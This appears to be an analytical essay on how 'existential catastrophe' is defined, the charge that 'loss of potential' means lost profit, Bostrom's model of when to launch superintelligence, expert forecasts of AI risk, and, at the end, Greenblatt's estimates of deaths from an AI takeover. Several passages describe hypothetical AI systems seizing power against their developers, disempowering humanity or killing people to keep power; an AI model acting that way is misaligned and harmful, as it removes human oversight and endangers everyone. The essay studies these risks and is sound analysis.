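The test for stagnation is purely technological, so a civilization that stayed at today's level and was happy for a billion years would fail it. Critics see this definition as utopian about technology. On Greaves's approach, the same civilization fails only if it misses most of the possible value. Someone who thinks a long and comfortable life on Earth is most of what matters might value that future at 70 units instead of 20, in which case it wouldn't be a catastrophe. Greaves's test is better here because people using it have to say what they think is missing.

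Stagnation also has to last, which is difficult. If there is a 1% chance per century that progress resumes or civilization collapses, the chance that stagnation lasts 100,000 years is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Bostrom makes the same point without numbers and notes that stagnation could end in either progress or collapse. A believable case of permanent stagnation needs something that maintains it, such as a world government whose surveillance prevents any rebellion from succeeding.

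Permanent disempowerment usually belongs under flawed realization. Bostrom's 2002 paper has a similar class, "shrieks", which includes a superintelligence that takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was programmed with. But how much potential is lost depends on what the new rulers do. If they treat humans well and fill the galaxy with flourishing lives, most of the future's value might survive. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would still count its absence as a loss, perhaps a large one.

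Suppose that AI rulers nobody could remove would produce a future worth 90 units if they were good and 5 if they were bad. With α at 50%, disempowerment is an existential catastrophe in expectation unless the chance of good rulers is at least 53%.

Uncertainty about values is another reason to count disempowerment as catastrophic. Bostrom argues that people may be badly mistaken about which futures are best, so they should preserve their ability to learn and change course. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was badly flawed. If humanity had permanently lost power, it could not correct the mistake.

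### Catastrophes without deaths, and the end of Homo sapiens

An existential catastrophe, measured by lost potential, can happen without a single death. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a regime that controls the world for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They date the existential catastrophe to the takeover, because little of humanity's potential remained by the time of the eruption.

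Human extinction in the strict sense leaves no descendants of any kind, but Homo sapiens could disappear and leave successors. If humans gradually changed themselves into something else, or if AI systems replaced them, Greaves would not necessarily count this as a catastrophe. Her judgment depends on whether the successors are intelligent and sentient, meaning capable of experience. She adds that even replacement by AI without experiences might not be an existential catastrophe if the AI created large numbers of other beings that live well.

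Ord takes a similar view. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his remark that "humanity" should include any new moral agents that humans give rise to. This would exclude aliens and any other species that evolved on Earth after humans had gone. Convergence Analysis accepts the odd consequence that an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all, for instance if aliens would make good use of humanity's part of the universe.

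Under this definition, an AI system could kill all eight billion people and fill the galaxy with happy minds without causing an existential catastrophe. Defenders of the definition can still call the killing the worst crime in history, since the definition measures only the loss of future potential. But they should say this explicitly, because most people who hear that an outcome is "not an existential catastrophe" will assume that some people survived.

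It would also be hard to know whether the successors were worthy. Bostrom describes a wealthy and capable future run by machines that have no experiences, so nobody enjoys the wealth. If the chance that AI successors are sentient is 40%, and the future is worth 100 units if they are and nothing if they aren't, replacing humanity with them loses 60 units in expectation, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%.

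### People who never exist

Most of the 10^16 people in Bostrom's calculation will never exist if humanity goes extinct, and it isn't obvious that somebody who never exists can lose anything. On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive today, Parfit's comparison is reversed. If a sudden death takes 40 years from the average person, the war that kills 99% of people destroys about 317 billion years of life, 99 times the roughly 3 billion lost if the last 1% die too.

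Bostrom considered this view in 2003. He accepted that on its simplest version, extinction would be comparable in badness to poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. He then argued that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Those people would have an enormous amount to lose from extinction.

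This reply makes survival more important, but it also gives a person-affecting utilitarian a reason for speed, because anyone who dies of old age before the technology arrives misses the benefit. Bostrom himself says that such a utilitarian has to balance safety against speed. The argument that safety should always come first therefore works only for people who give moral weight to lives that might never begin.

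Other reasons to care about the future don't require counting possible people. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes science, art and the hope of a more just society. Extinction would end that project, which many people alive today care about. People may also owe it to their ancestors to pass on what they inherited. These are good reasons to think extinction is worse than the deaths alone, but they don't support anything like a million-to-one ratio.

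The objection is weaker for catastrophes that humanity survives. People living under a permanent world dictatorship, for example, would exist and could suffer from it. Greaves points out that even people who doubt that extinction is enormously bad are likely to count a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

### Disagreement about what is good

Whether a future counts as an existential disaster can depend on what "desirable" means. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the example of a smooth and safe transition to an otherwise good future eighty years from now. If a good future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, this would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died before the transition. If it doesn't matter who enjoys the future, the same transition would be a great success.

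Bostrom accepts that existential risk is partly an evaluative idea and compares it to democracy. People disagree about borderline democracies, but nobody thinks a jar of pebbles is one. Likewise, almost everyone would call it a catastrophe if a few people lived miserably for ever in a ruined ecosystem, surrounded by technology that could have helped them. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it is less useful for AI because people disagree about some of the likely cases, such as benevolent AI rule or a gradual merger of humans and machines.

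When it is unclear whether an event would be bad, Bostrom suggests treating it as bad if it might be bad and is certainly not good. This test is sensible but covers few of the hard cases. For example, it doesn't cover rule by a benevolent AI, because that might be very good.

A descriptive definition would avoid the problem, but Greaves notes that the only one in use is premature extinction. As a compromise, she starts from the evaluative definition and then describes, in factual terms, the main events that seem to meet it. Forecasters could then estimate the chance of a listed event, such as a single government controlling the whole world in 2100, without agreeing on how much value it would destroy.

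### How much loss is drastic

The choice of α determined whether stagnation counted in the example, and the theory doesn't determine whether 50% or 90% is right. Greaves accepts a vague α because "existential catastrophe" is itself a vague idea. Reporting the estimated loss along with the label would remove most of the difficulty, since two people who agree that stagnation means a loss of 80 units have little left to disagree about.

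A 50% threshold for a catastrophic event is harder to apply to a gradual decline. If people hand decisions to AI systems in ten separate steps, and each step permanently removes 20% of the remaining value, a future that was worth 100 units ends up worth 0.8^10 × 100, or about 11 units. Humanity has then lost about 89% of its prospects, although no single step removed more than 20%.

Greaves considers, but doesn't choose, a definition that handles slow changes well. The test is whether a large fraction of the future's expected value, calculated using objective chances, disappears between two dates. Greaves is wary of this definition because it is unclear which scientific theory should supply the chances. For slow changes, that drawback is probably worth accepting, since the alternative is to search for a decisive moment that may not exist.

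### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures would be worse than no future. If AI systems created vast numbers of minds and tortured them for millions of years, the future might be worth −500 units. Falling from 100 units to −500 would be a loss of 600, six times the loss from extinction, but both events would carry the same label. Bostrom was aware of this, but the 2012 paper sets aside his "hellish" level of severity.

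The shared label can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a policy removes a 2% chance of extinction but creates a 1% chance of the −500 future. Under maxipok, the policy is an improvement because it lowers the total chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. But it prevents an expected loss of 2 units and creates an expected loss of 6. Someone who is given only the probability of "existential catastrophe", and not the size of the losses, will not see this.

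Requiring permanence leaves out some suffering. In an example from Greaves, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people who all live in torment this century, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. The harm could equal that of extinction, but it isn't permanent in the usual sense. Greaves would exclude the case as unrealistic. It looks less unrealistic if computers can one day run 10^38 minds at once, as the main calculation in *Astronomical Waste* assumes.

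The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* usefully treats extreme suffering as a separate category. The distinction matters most to people who think preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness. Some of them might consider a painless extinction no great loss, or even a relief, but they most want to prevent a future full of torture.

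## Does "loss of potential" turn catastrophe into lost profit?

When "existential catastrophe" is defined to include comfortable but permanent stagnation, some critics suspect that it has come to mean somebody's lost profit. Companies that sell new technology would lose a lot of money in a stagnant world, and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned of existential risk.

The suspicion that "loss of potential" means lost profit usually mixes four accusations. The first is that writers on existential risk equate humanity's potential with a technological utopia, so that failing to build it counts as a disaster. The second is that AI companies talk about extinction because it helps their business. The third is that people who stand to gain from AI judge its dangers too leniently. The fourth is that the definition literally measures money. These accusations need separate answers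 because whether a definition is sound doesn't depend on the motives of the people who use it.

### Potential as a technological utopia

The philosopher Émile Torres, who criticised Bostrom's grid in 2015, had a broader objection by 2023. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Torres contrasts the common meaning of "existential risk", human extinction, with the academic one. According to Torres, the academic meaning covers anything that would stop people from colonising the universe and running huge computer simulations full of happy digital minds. Bostrom has estimated that there could be 10^58 such minds, but Torres sees no moral disaster in their never existing.

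Torres blames a cluster of movements with many followers in Silicon Valley. They include transhumanism, which aims to improve humans through technology, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. In a 2024 paper on these movements, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru mainly criticize AGI itself. They argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that has no defined purpose, and that the wish to build AGI has roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

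The best evidence for the charge of utopianism is that Bostrom counts humanity as stagnant if it never reaches "a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" feasible. The Truthdig essay objects that this test leaves out how Muslims, feminists or disabled people, for example, might picture a good future.

The objection applies to some definitions more than others. Suppose one person values a galaxy full of digital minds at 100 units and a permanent, comfortable life on Earth at 20. Another, who cares most about small communities and wild places, values the galaxy at 10 and life on Earth at 100. On Bostrom's list, staying on Earth forever at today's level of technology is an existential catastrophe whichever of them is right. The expected-value test that Greaves prefers gives a different answer for each. If each had expected the future they favour, the first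 would count staying on Earth as a catastrophe, and the second would count colonising the galaxy as one.

Torres is therefore right about Bostrom's stagnation clause but wrong about potential in general. Ord's short definition doesn't mention any technology, although he clearly hopes in *The Precipice* that humanity will reach other stars.

Leaving the values open creates a different problem, because somebody has to choose them, and so far a small group of researchers has chosen most of them. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, want scholars of existential risk to acknowledge their moral assumptions and make the field's judgements more democratic. Their proposal is compatible with a definition based on expected value, because many more people could help decide what counts as valuable.

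Torres also fears that the definition makes enormous numbers of deaths look acceptable. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in *Time* that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent advanced AI. Torres cites an estimate that about 3 billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, so about 5 billion would die.

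Someone who counts only people alive today would prefer that war to certain extinction, because it kills fewer people. But they should reject the war if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. If they also count the 10^16 future lives that Bostrom thinks the Earth could support, and assume that the war's survivors would rebuild, the threshold falls to 0.00005%.

Few people who use the definition would start a nuclear war over a chance that small. The definition measures severity, and they can also hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the highest expected value. But anyone who combines the definition with a simple rule of maximising expected value will conclude that they should start the war, so Torres has good reason to worry about the combination.

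### Is value the same as revenue?

The literal accusation that catastrophe has been redefined as lost profit is hard to trace to an author. Landry and Ellen, critics of general AI, seem the most likely source, but no statement of it has turned up in their writing. The nearest passage instead concerns private gain as a source of bias. Torres comes close by describing Bostrom's vision as capitalist, but that complaint is about maximising how much an economy can produce, rather than who profits from it.

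By "value", Bostrom and Ord mean how good the future would be, including how well its inhabitants live, so it is false that they reduce catastrophe to lost profit. Bostrom gives the example of a wealthy future run by machines with no experiences. Companies in that future would be very profitable, but he would still call it an existential catastrophe, and so would Ord.

Investors can also lose a lot of money without an existential catastrophe. If governments banned advanced AI for fifty years, investors might lose trillions of dollars and some AI companies would go bankrupt. But if development then resumed safely, humanity would have lost fifty years out of perhaps a billion, or one part in 20 million, which is not close to an existential catastrophe under any of the definitions. Even *Astronomical Waste*, which treats delay as an enormous loss, concludes that safety should come first.

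Laws and companies do use money in their thresholds, but as a measure of damage. California's definition excludes falls in share prices. OpenAI's "economic damage" has no such exclusion and comes closest of these definitions to counting investors' losses, but OpenAI did not derive it from humanity's potential.

A more plausible version of the accusation is that if not having advanced AI is a loss, then a rule that delays it does harm, and a company can oppose the rule on moral grounds while also protecting its revenue. Whether the company's argument works depends on what harm the delay does and who suffers it.

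### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues in detail that waiting to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) does serious harm. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

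The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

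(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Critics of the paper pointed out that an average can hide a terrible distribution. If a launch killed 97% of people and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would accept the deal. Bostrom also considers that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many, but the typical adjustment he takes from health economics lowers the simple model's limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. The adjustment reflects how one person values a longer life and doesn't address the unfairness of killing most people for the benefit of a few.

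A more realistic choice is when to launch. Safety research reduces the risk each year, but people die while they wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, which values all years of life equally, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. In the model, the best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, after about eight months.

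The death rate in this model is too high for the near future. At 2.5% a year, 200 million people would die in the first year. The real figure is 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78%. The model spreads deaths evenly over time to match a life expectancy of 40 years, whereas most of the real deaths will come later, when today's young people are old. Using 0.78% in the formula raises the recommended wait from eight months to 11 years. This overcorrects somewhat, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but it makes a delay of several years look much more reasonable. But Bostrom's later models assume rapid safety progress once researchers can study the finished system, which could shorten the wait again.

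The answer changes even more if future generations count. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers the trade-off for humanity as a whole. The drawback of waiting is then the chance that another existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, happens first. With an invented figure of 0.1% a year for that chance, and the same rate of safety progress, it is best to wait until the risk from AI is below 1%.

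| Who or what counts | Annual loss from waiting | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| People alive today, with the current death rate | 0.78% | 6.2% | 11 years |
| Humanity's long future | 0.1% (invented) | 0.9% | 29 years |

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The formula gives a figure like that if other existential risks are as high as about 0.5% a year. If they are negligible, it implies that humanity should wait until the risk from AI is negligible too. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best when future generations count, but leaves that analysis for later work.

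The interests of people alive today also differ. In the basic model, someone so ill that they have a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a 48% risk from a launch. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so hurrying would barely improve their safety over the next few years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and are often less able to wait.

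In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the paper leaves out future generations, most of people's actual preferences, and consent. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He also complains that the author can use the paper's stated limits to disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally.

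Bostrom says clearly that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, so leaving out future generations is a declared limit of the paper. The point about consent is harder to answer because, even if only people alive today count, the calculation combines the interests of people who would choose differently. Those who would refuse the surgery have to undergo it anyway.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, posting as MatthewJBar, makes a similar argument in an online exchange about regulation. He says he will fight regulations that delay medical progress and so cause billions of deaths. He admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. He also rejects the view that, because so many potential future people are at stake, acceleration would be wrong even at low risk.

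Barnett's position shows why the profit accusation is backwards. Counting only people alive today gives a company the strongest argument for moving fast, because they are the ones who will die during a delay. Counting humanity's lost potential usually strengthens the case for delay.

### Pricing a catastrophe without counting profit

Economists have a standard way to price the risk of death that doesn't involve anyone's profit. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay or accept for small changes in that risk. For example, if 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 for a job that adds a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they receive $10 million in total and the added risk kills one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Agencies in the United States use values of roughly this size.

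Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this idea to AI in a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing existential risk. If a person faces a 1% risk of death, avoiding it is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

That is more than the country's annual output per person, which was about $86,000 in 2024. If the danger is spread over twenty years, the sum comes to $5,000 per person each year, or nearly 6% of output. Jones concludes that spending about 5% of output a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Spending that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth about a tenth as much.

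Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he considered, his formal model justified spending at least 1% of output each year to reduce AI risk, even with no weight given to future generations.

Wealth plays a larger part in an earlier paper, where Jones asks how long a society should run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Under one common assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value to people, the society should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming vastly richer. If extra income loses its value faster, the society should accept a much smaller chance. If AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the tolerable risk rises again. This trades lives for wealth, but the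 wealth is what people consume, and company profits play no separate role.

In a related argument, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now. They note that the usual longtermist argument treats the absence of future generations as an enormous moral loss, which many people don't accept. Taken seriously, it could also demand sacrifices from people today that voters would never accept.

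Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley judge that a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over a decade could cut existential risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point. For 330 million Americans, that would prevent 330,000 deaths on average. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $3.3 trillion, about eight times the cost, counting only Americans alive today. The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much the precautions would reduce the risk. If they reduced it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the benefit would be $330 billion, and the package could cost more than that.

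Cost-benefit analysis is a limited measure of severity because it counts the death of the last 1% of people as 1% of the total loss. It therefore gives little support to a bunker that would save a few thousand people and allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley suggest that many citizens would pay a modest amount for such projects out of concern for the future, and that governments could count this willingness to pay as well.

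Rich people can pay more for safety than poor people, so estimates based on what people pay put a lower price on a death in a poor country. The worry that money distorts judgements of catastrophe applies more to these estimates than to Bostrom's definition. A government can avoid the problem by using one value for everybody, as American agencies generally do within the United States.

### Extinction talk as a business strategy

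*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In 1953, tobacco executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies avoid regulation in a different way, by emphasising enormous future dangers, which make current harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and by presenting themselves as the only people who can control the technology.

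Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and then praised voluntary rules designed by AI companies. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the act.

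AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) helps explain how such a strategy might work. It describes the view that the possibility of extinction or subjugation "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". A politician who accepts that view has a reason to postpone action on discrimination.

The timing also has a more innocent explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after those official documents and before the warnings, and it made many people think powerful AI was much closer. Several prominent signatories of the 2023 statements, including the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, did not run AI companies. Much of what historians know about the tobacco industry's strategy comes from internal documents released through lawsuits, and Kayser-Bril cites nothing comparable for AI. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the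 story worked than that they agreed on it in secret.

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. If the story served their interests, he reasoned, they should have been promoting it. Most were doing the opposite:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016.
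- Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven the same year.

Musk was the only current head of such a company who had said explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg, who didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world, met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings.

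The dispute over California's SB 1047 supports the same conclusion. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, though companies that wanted attention on distant dangers might have welcomed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Lovely's review is better evidence about the technology giants than about the specialised AI companies, whose leaders did warn of extinction. OpenAI is the hardest case. In 2015, before the company existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and he didn't mention extinction in a 2024 essay on the future of AI. A sceptic can say that Altman used the fear to attract money and talent, then dropped it when regulation became a threat. Lovely thinks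 that the early statements were sincere and that pressure from investors and regulators changed the emphasis. He also quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had talked privately with the people involved and found that their concern was usually genuine. The employee is anonymous and hardly neutral, so this adds only a little.

A chief executive who sincerely fears extinction may still benefit from talking about it, since doing so can impress investors and distract from a lawsuit over biased software. For policy, it matters more whether the warnings displaced action on present harms. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers both systemic risk and everyday uses such as screening job applicants, so any displacement in Europe was at most partial.

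### Judges with something to gain

The accusation that companies exaggerate the danger is almost the opposite of the accusation that they judge it leniently, but both could be true. For instance, an executive could exaggerate a remote danger in public and underestimate the danger of the model about to go on sale.

*Bias in Evaluating AGI X-Risks*, adapted from an essay by Landry, comes closest to making the charge of leniency. It argues that correcting for bias matters especially where there are "extreme levels of private gains" at stake, either billions of dollars or the prestige of hundreds of career scientists. It doesn't say which way the bias runs, and Landry says he isn't accusing any particular person or project. The point about prestige also applies to safety researchers, whose funding and reputations may depend on the danger being large.

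Haggstrom praises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for discussing the risks of AI openly, but suspects him of motivated reasoning about the need to press ahead. Haggstrom thinks glory and ambition probably influence Amodei more than money does. He may be right, but he infers the motive from passages in Amodei's essay that would read much the same if Amodei had reached his conclusion honestly.

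Private interests can affect decisions even if nobody's judgement is biased. Binder notes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a larger gamble than would be best for humanity. In the earlier example, counting only people alive today allows a launch at a risk of 6.2%, while counting the long future requires waiting until the risk falls to 0.9%. Two executives who agree about the probability of extinction and its consequences could therefore differ nearly sevenfold in the risk they accept, depending on whose losses they count. A company that wants outsiders to trust its decision should publish the risk it is willing to accept and whose losses it has counted, along with its estimate of the danger.

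### Where the charges stick

The literal charge, that "loss of potential" means lost profit, fails against every definition based on potential. The charge of utopianism does apply to Bostrom's treatment of stagnation, though he could answer it by dropping the technological test and asking only how much value a stagnant civilization would miss. Greaves's definition already works that way, so the charge doesn't apply to it. The charge that companies use extinction as a business strategy fits most of the technology giants badly. It may fit some executives, most plausibly Altman, but the public record doesn't prove it even for him. It is reasonable to suspect anyone with a large stake in AI of leniency, but that would affect how they estimate and accept risk, not whether the definition they use is sound.

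## How much the estimated risk depends on the definition

The most direct way to find out how much a definition matters is to ask the same people about two different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 tournament on existential risks, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly near-term political and economic ones. The participants worked in teams from June to October and wrote out their reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on the long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

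An analysis by Hadshar and the institute gives the median forecasts for 2100 for catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors). These can be compared with the superforecasters' figures for two other threats.

| Threat, and who forecast it | More than 10% of humans die | Fewer than 5,000 left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
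| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |

Changing the definition therefore changes the AI figure by a factor of four to six. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any one person's beliefs. The definition also affects which threat looks worse. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction.

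Comparing estimates that use different definitions can also hide a disagreement. The experts' 3% for extinction is close to the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe, but on the same definition, the experts' figure is nearly six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction.

The low ratios for AI mean that forecasters expected an AI catastrophe to be unusually hard for humanity to survive. The superforecasters' medians imply about an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe of this size would end in extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear one. Some teams still doubted that AI would cause extinction, because they argued that an AI system would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places.

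These forecasts are now out of date. Participants last revised them on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, which gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

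A questionnaire after the tournament gives some idea of how faster progress would change the forecasts. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. This change is nearly as large as the one from switching definitions, though the comparison is rough because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause.

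### A gap of 167 times that almost closes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%, about 167 times as high.

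The same people also estimated the probability, over the next thousand years, of the institute's wider group of outcomes, which includes severe falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics said 30% and the worried group said 40%.

The wider definition alone may not explain why the gap closed, because the deadline was also extended by 900 years. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. On that assumption, widening the definition multiplies their forecast by 19, and extending the deadline multiplies it by another 13. The factor of 19 is probably too high, because the sceptics expected most of the change to come late. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

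### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

Most surveys of AI researchers don't ask about extinction alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey used three wordings of the question, and each respondent saw at most one.

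| What the question covered | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing either outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing either outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing either outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median estimate was twice as high under the second wording as under the first. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause these outcomes. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine.

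Another question in the survey asked researchers to assume that AI would eventually outperform humans at every task, then divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extremely bad category is at least as broad as extinction and disempowerment together, yet its mean was only 9%. Researchers may have given lower answers because they also had to assign probability to good outcomes. Wording alone can change an estimate by a factor of about two, so a difference of that size between two surveys is weak evidence that the definition affects people's estimates.

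The choice of respondents can matter more than either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median estimate between 40% and 60% on a close copy of the first wording, compared with the researchers' 5%. People who attend a public event on AI risk are not a random sample, and the organisers also added the condition that AI development continue unimpeded.

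In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, the mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI as the cause, so the estimates include other causes. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and most people who think the danger is negligible would not have been there.

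Respondents' comments show that they interpreted the same question differently, which the median doesn't reflect. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw "a significant chance of permanent human disempowerment", which this person thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own lives even now.

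Suppose two respondents both answer 25%. One means a 24% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment without deaths, and the other means the reverse. The expected number of deaths is 24 times as high under the first respondent's estimate. The survey records the same answer for both, although they would probably disagree about whether to spend money on shelters.

Chatbots may now make the combined figure look more settled than it is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models the first wording from the researchers' survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans, since their answers probably echo published surveys. If so, the answers would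 also fail to separate death from loss of power, as the surveys do.

### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Splitting the combined figure requires an estimate of how deadly a takeover would be. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives one in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He guesses that about 50% of people would die in a takeover on average, with a 25% chance that everyone would die as a result within 300 years.

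Greenblatt agrees with more pessimistic writers that AI systems with no reason to keep humans alive would kill them, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. His main point is that keeping them alive would take little time and few resources. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the growth by less than a month, and would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use. A very slight concern for humans could be enough reason to spare them, and so could the expectation of getting something in return from somebody else who cares about humans, such as an alien civilization the AI systems meet later.

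He then puts rough numbers on each step:

- There is an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because rival systems are racing each other. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that it works.
- After adjusting for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want rapid growth, he gets a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
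- An active wish to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to death, adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction.
- Killing people to win or keep power adds about 5 more.

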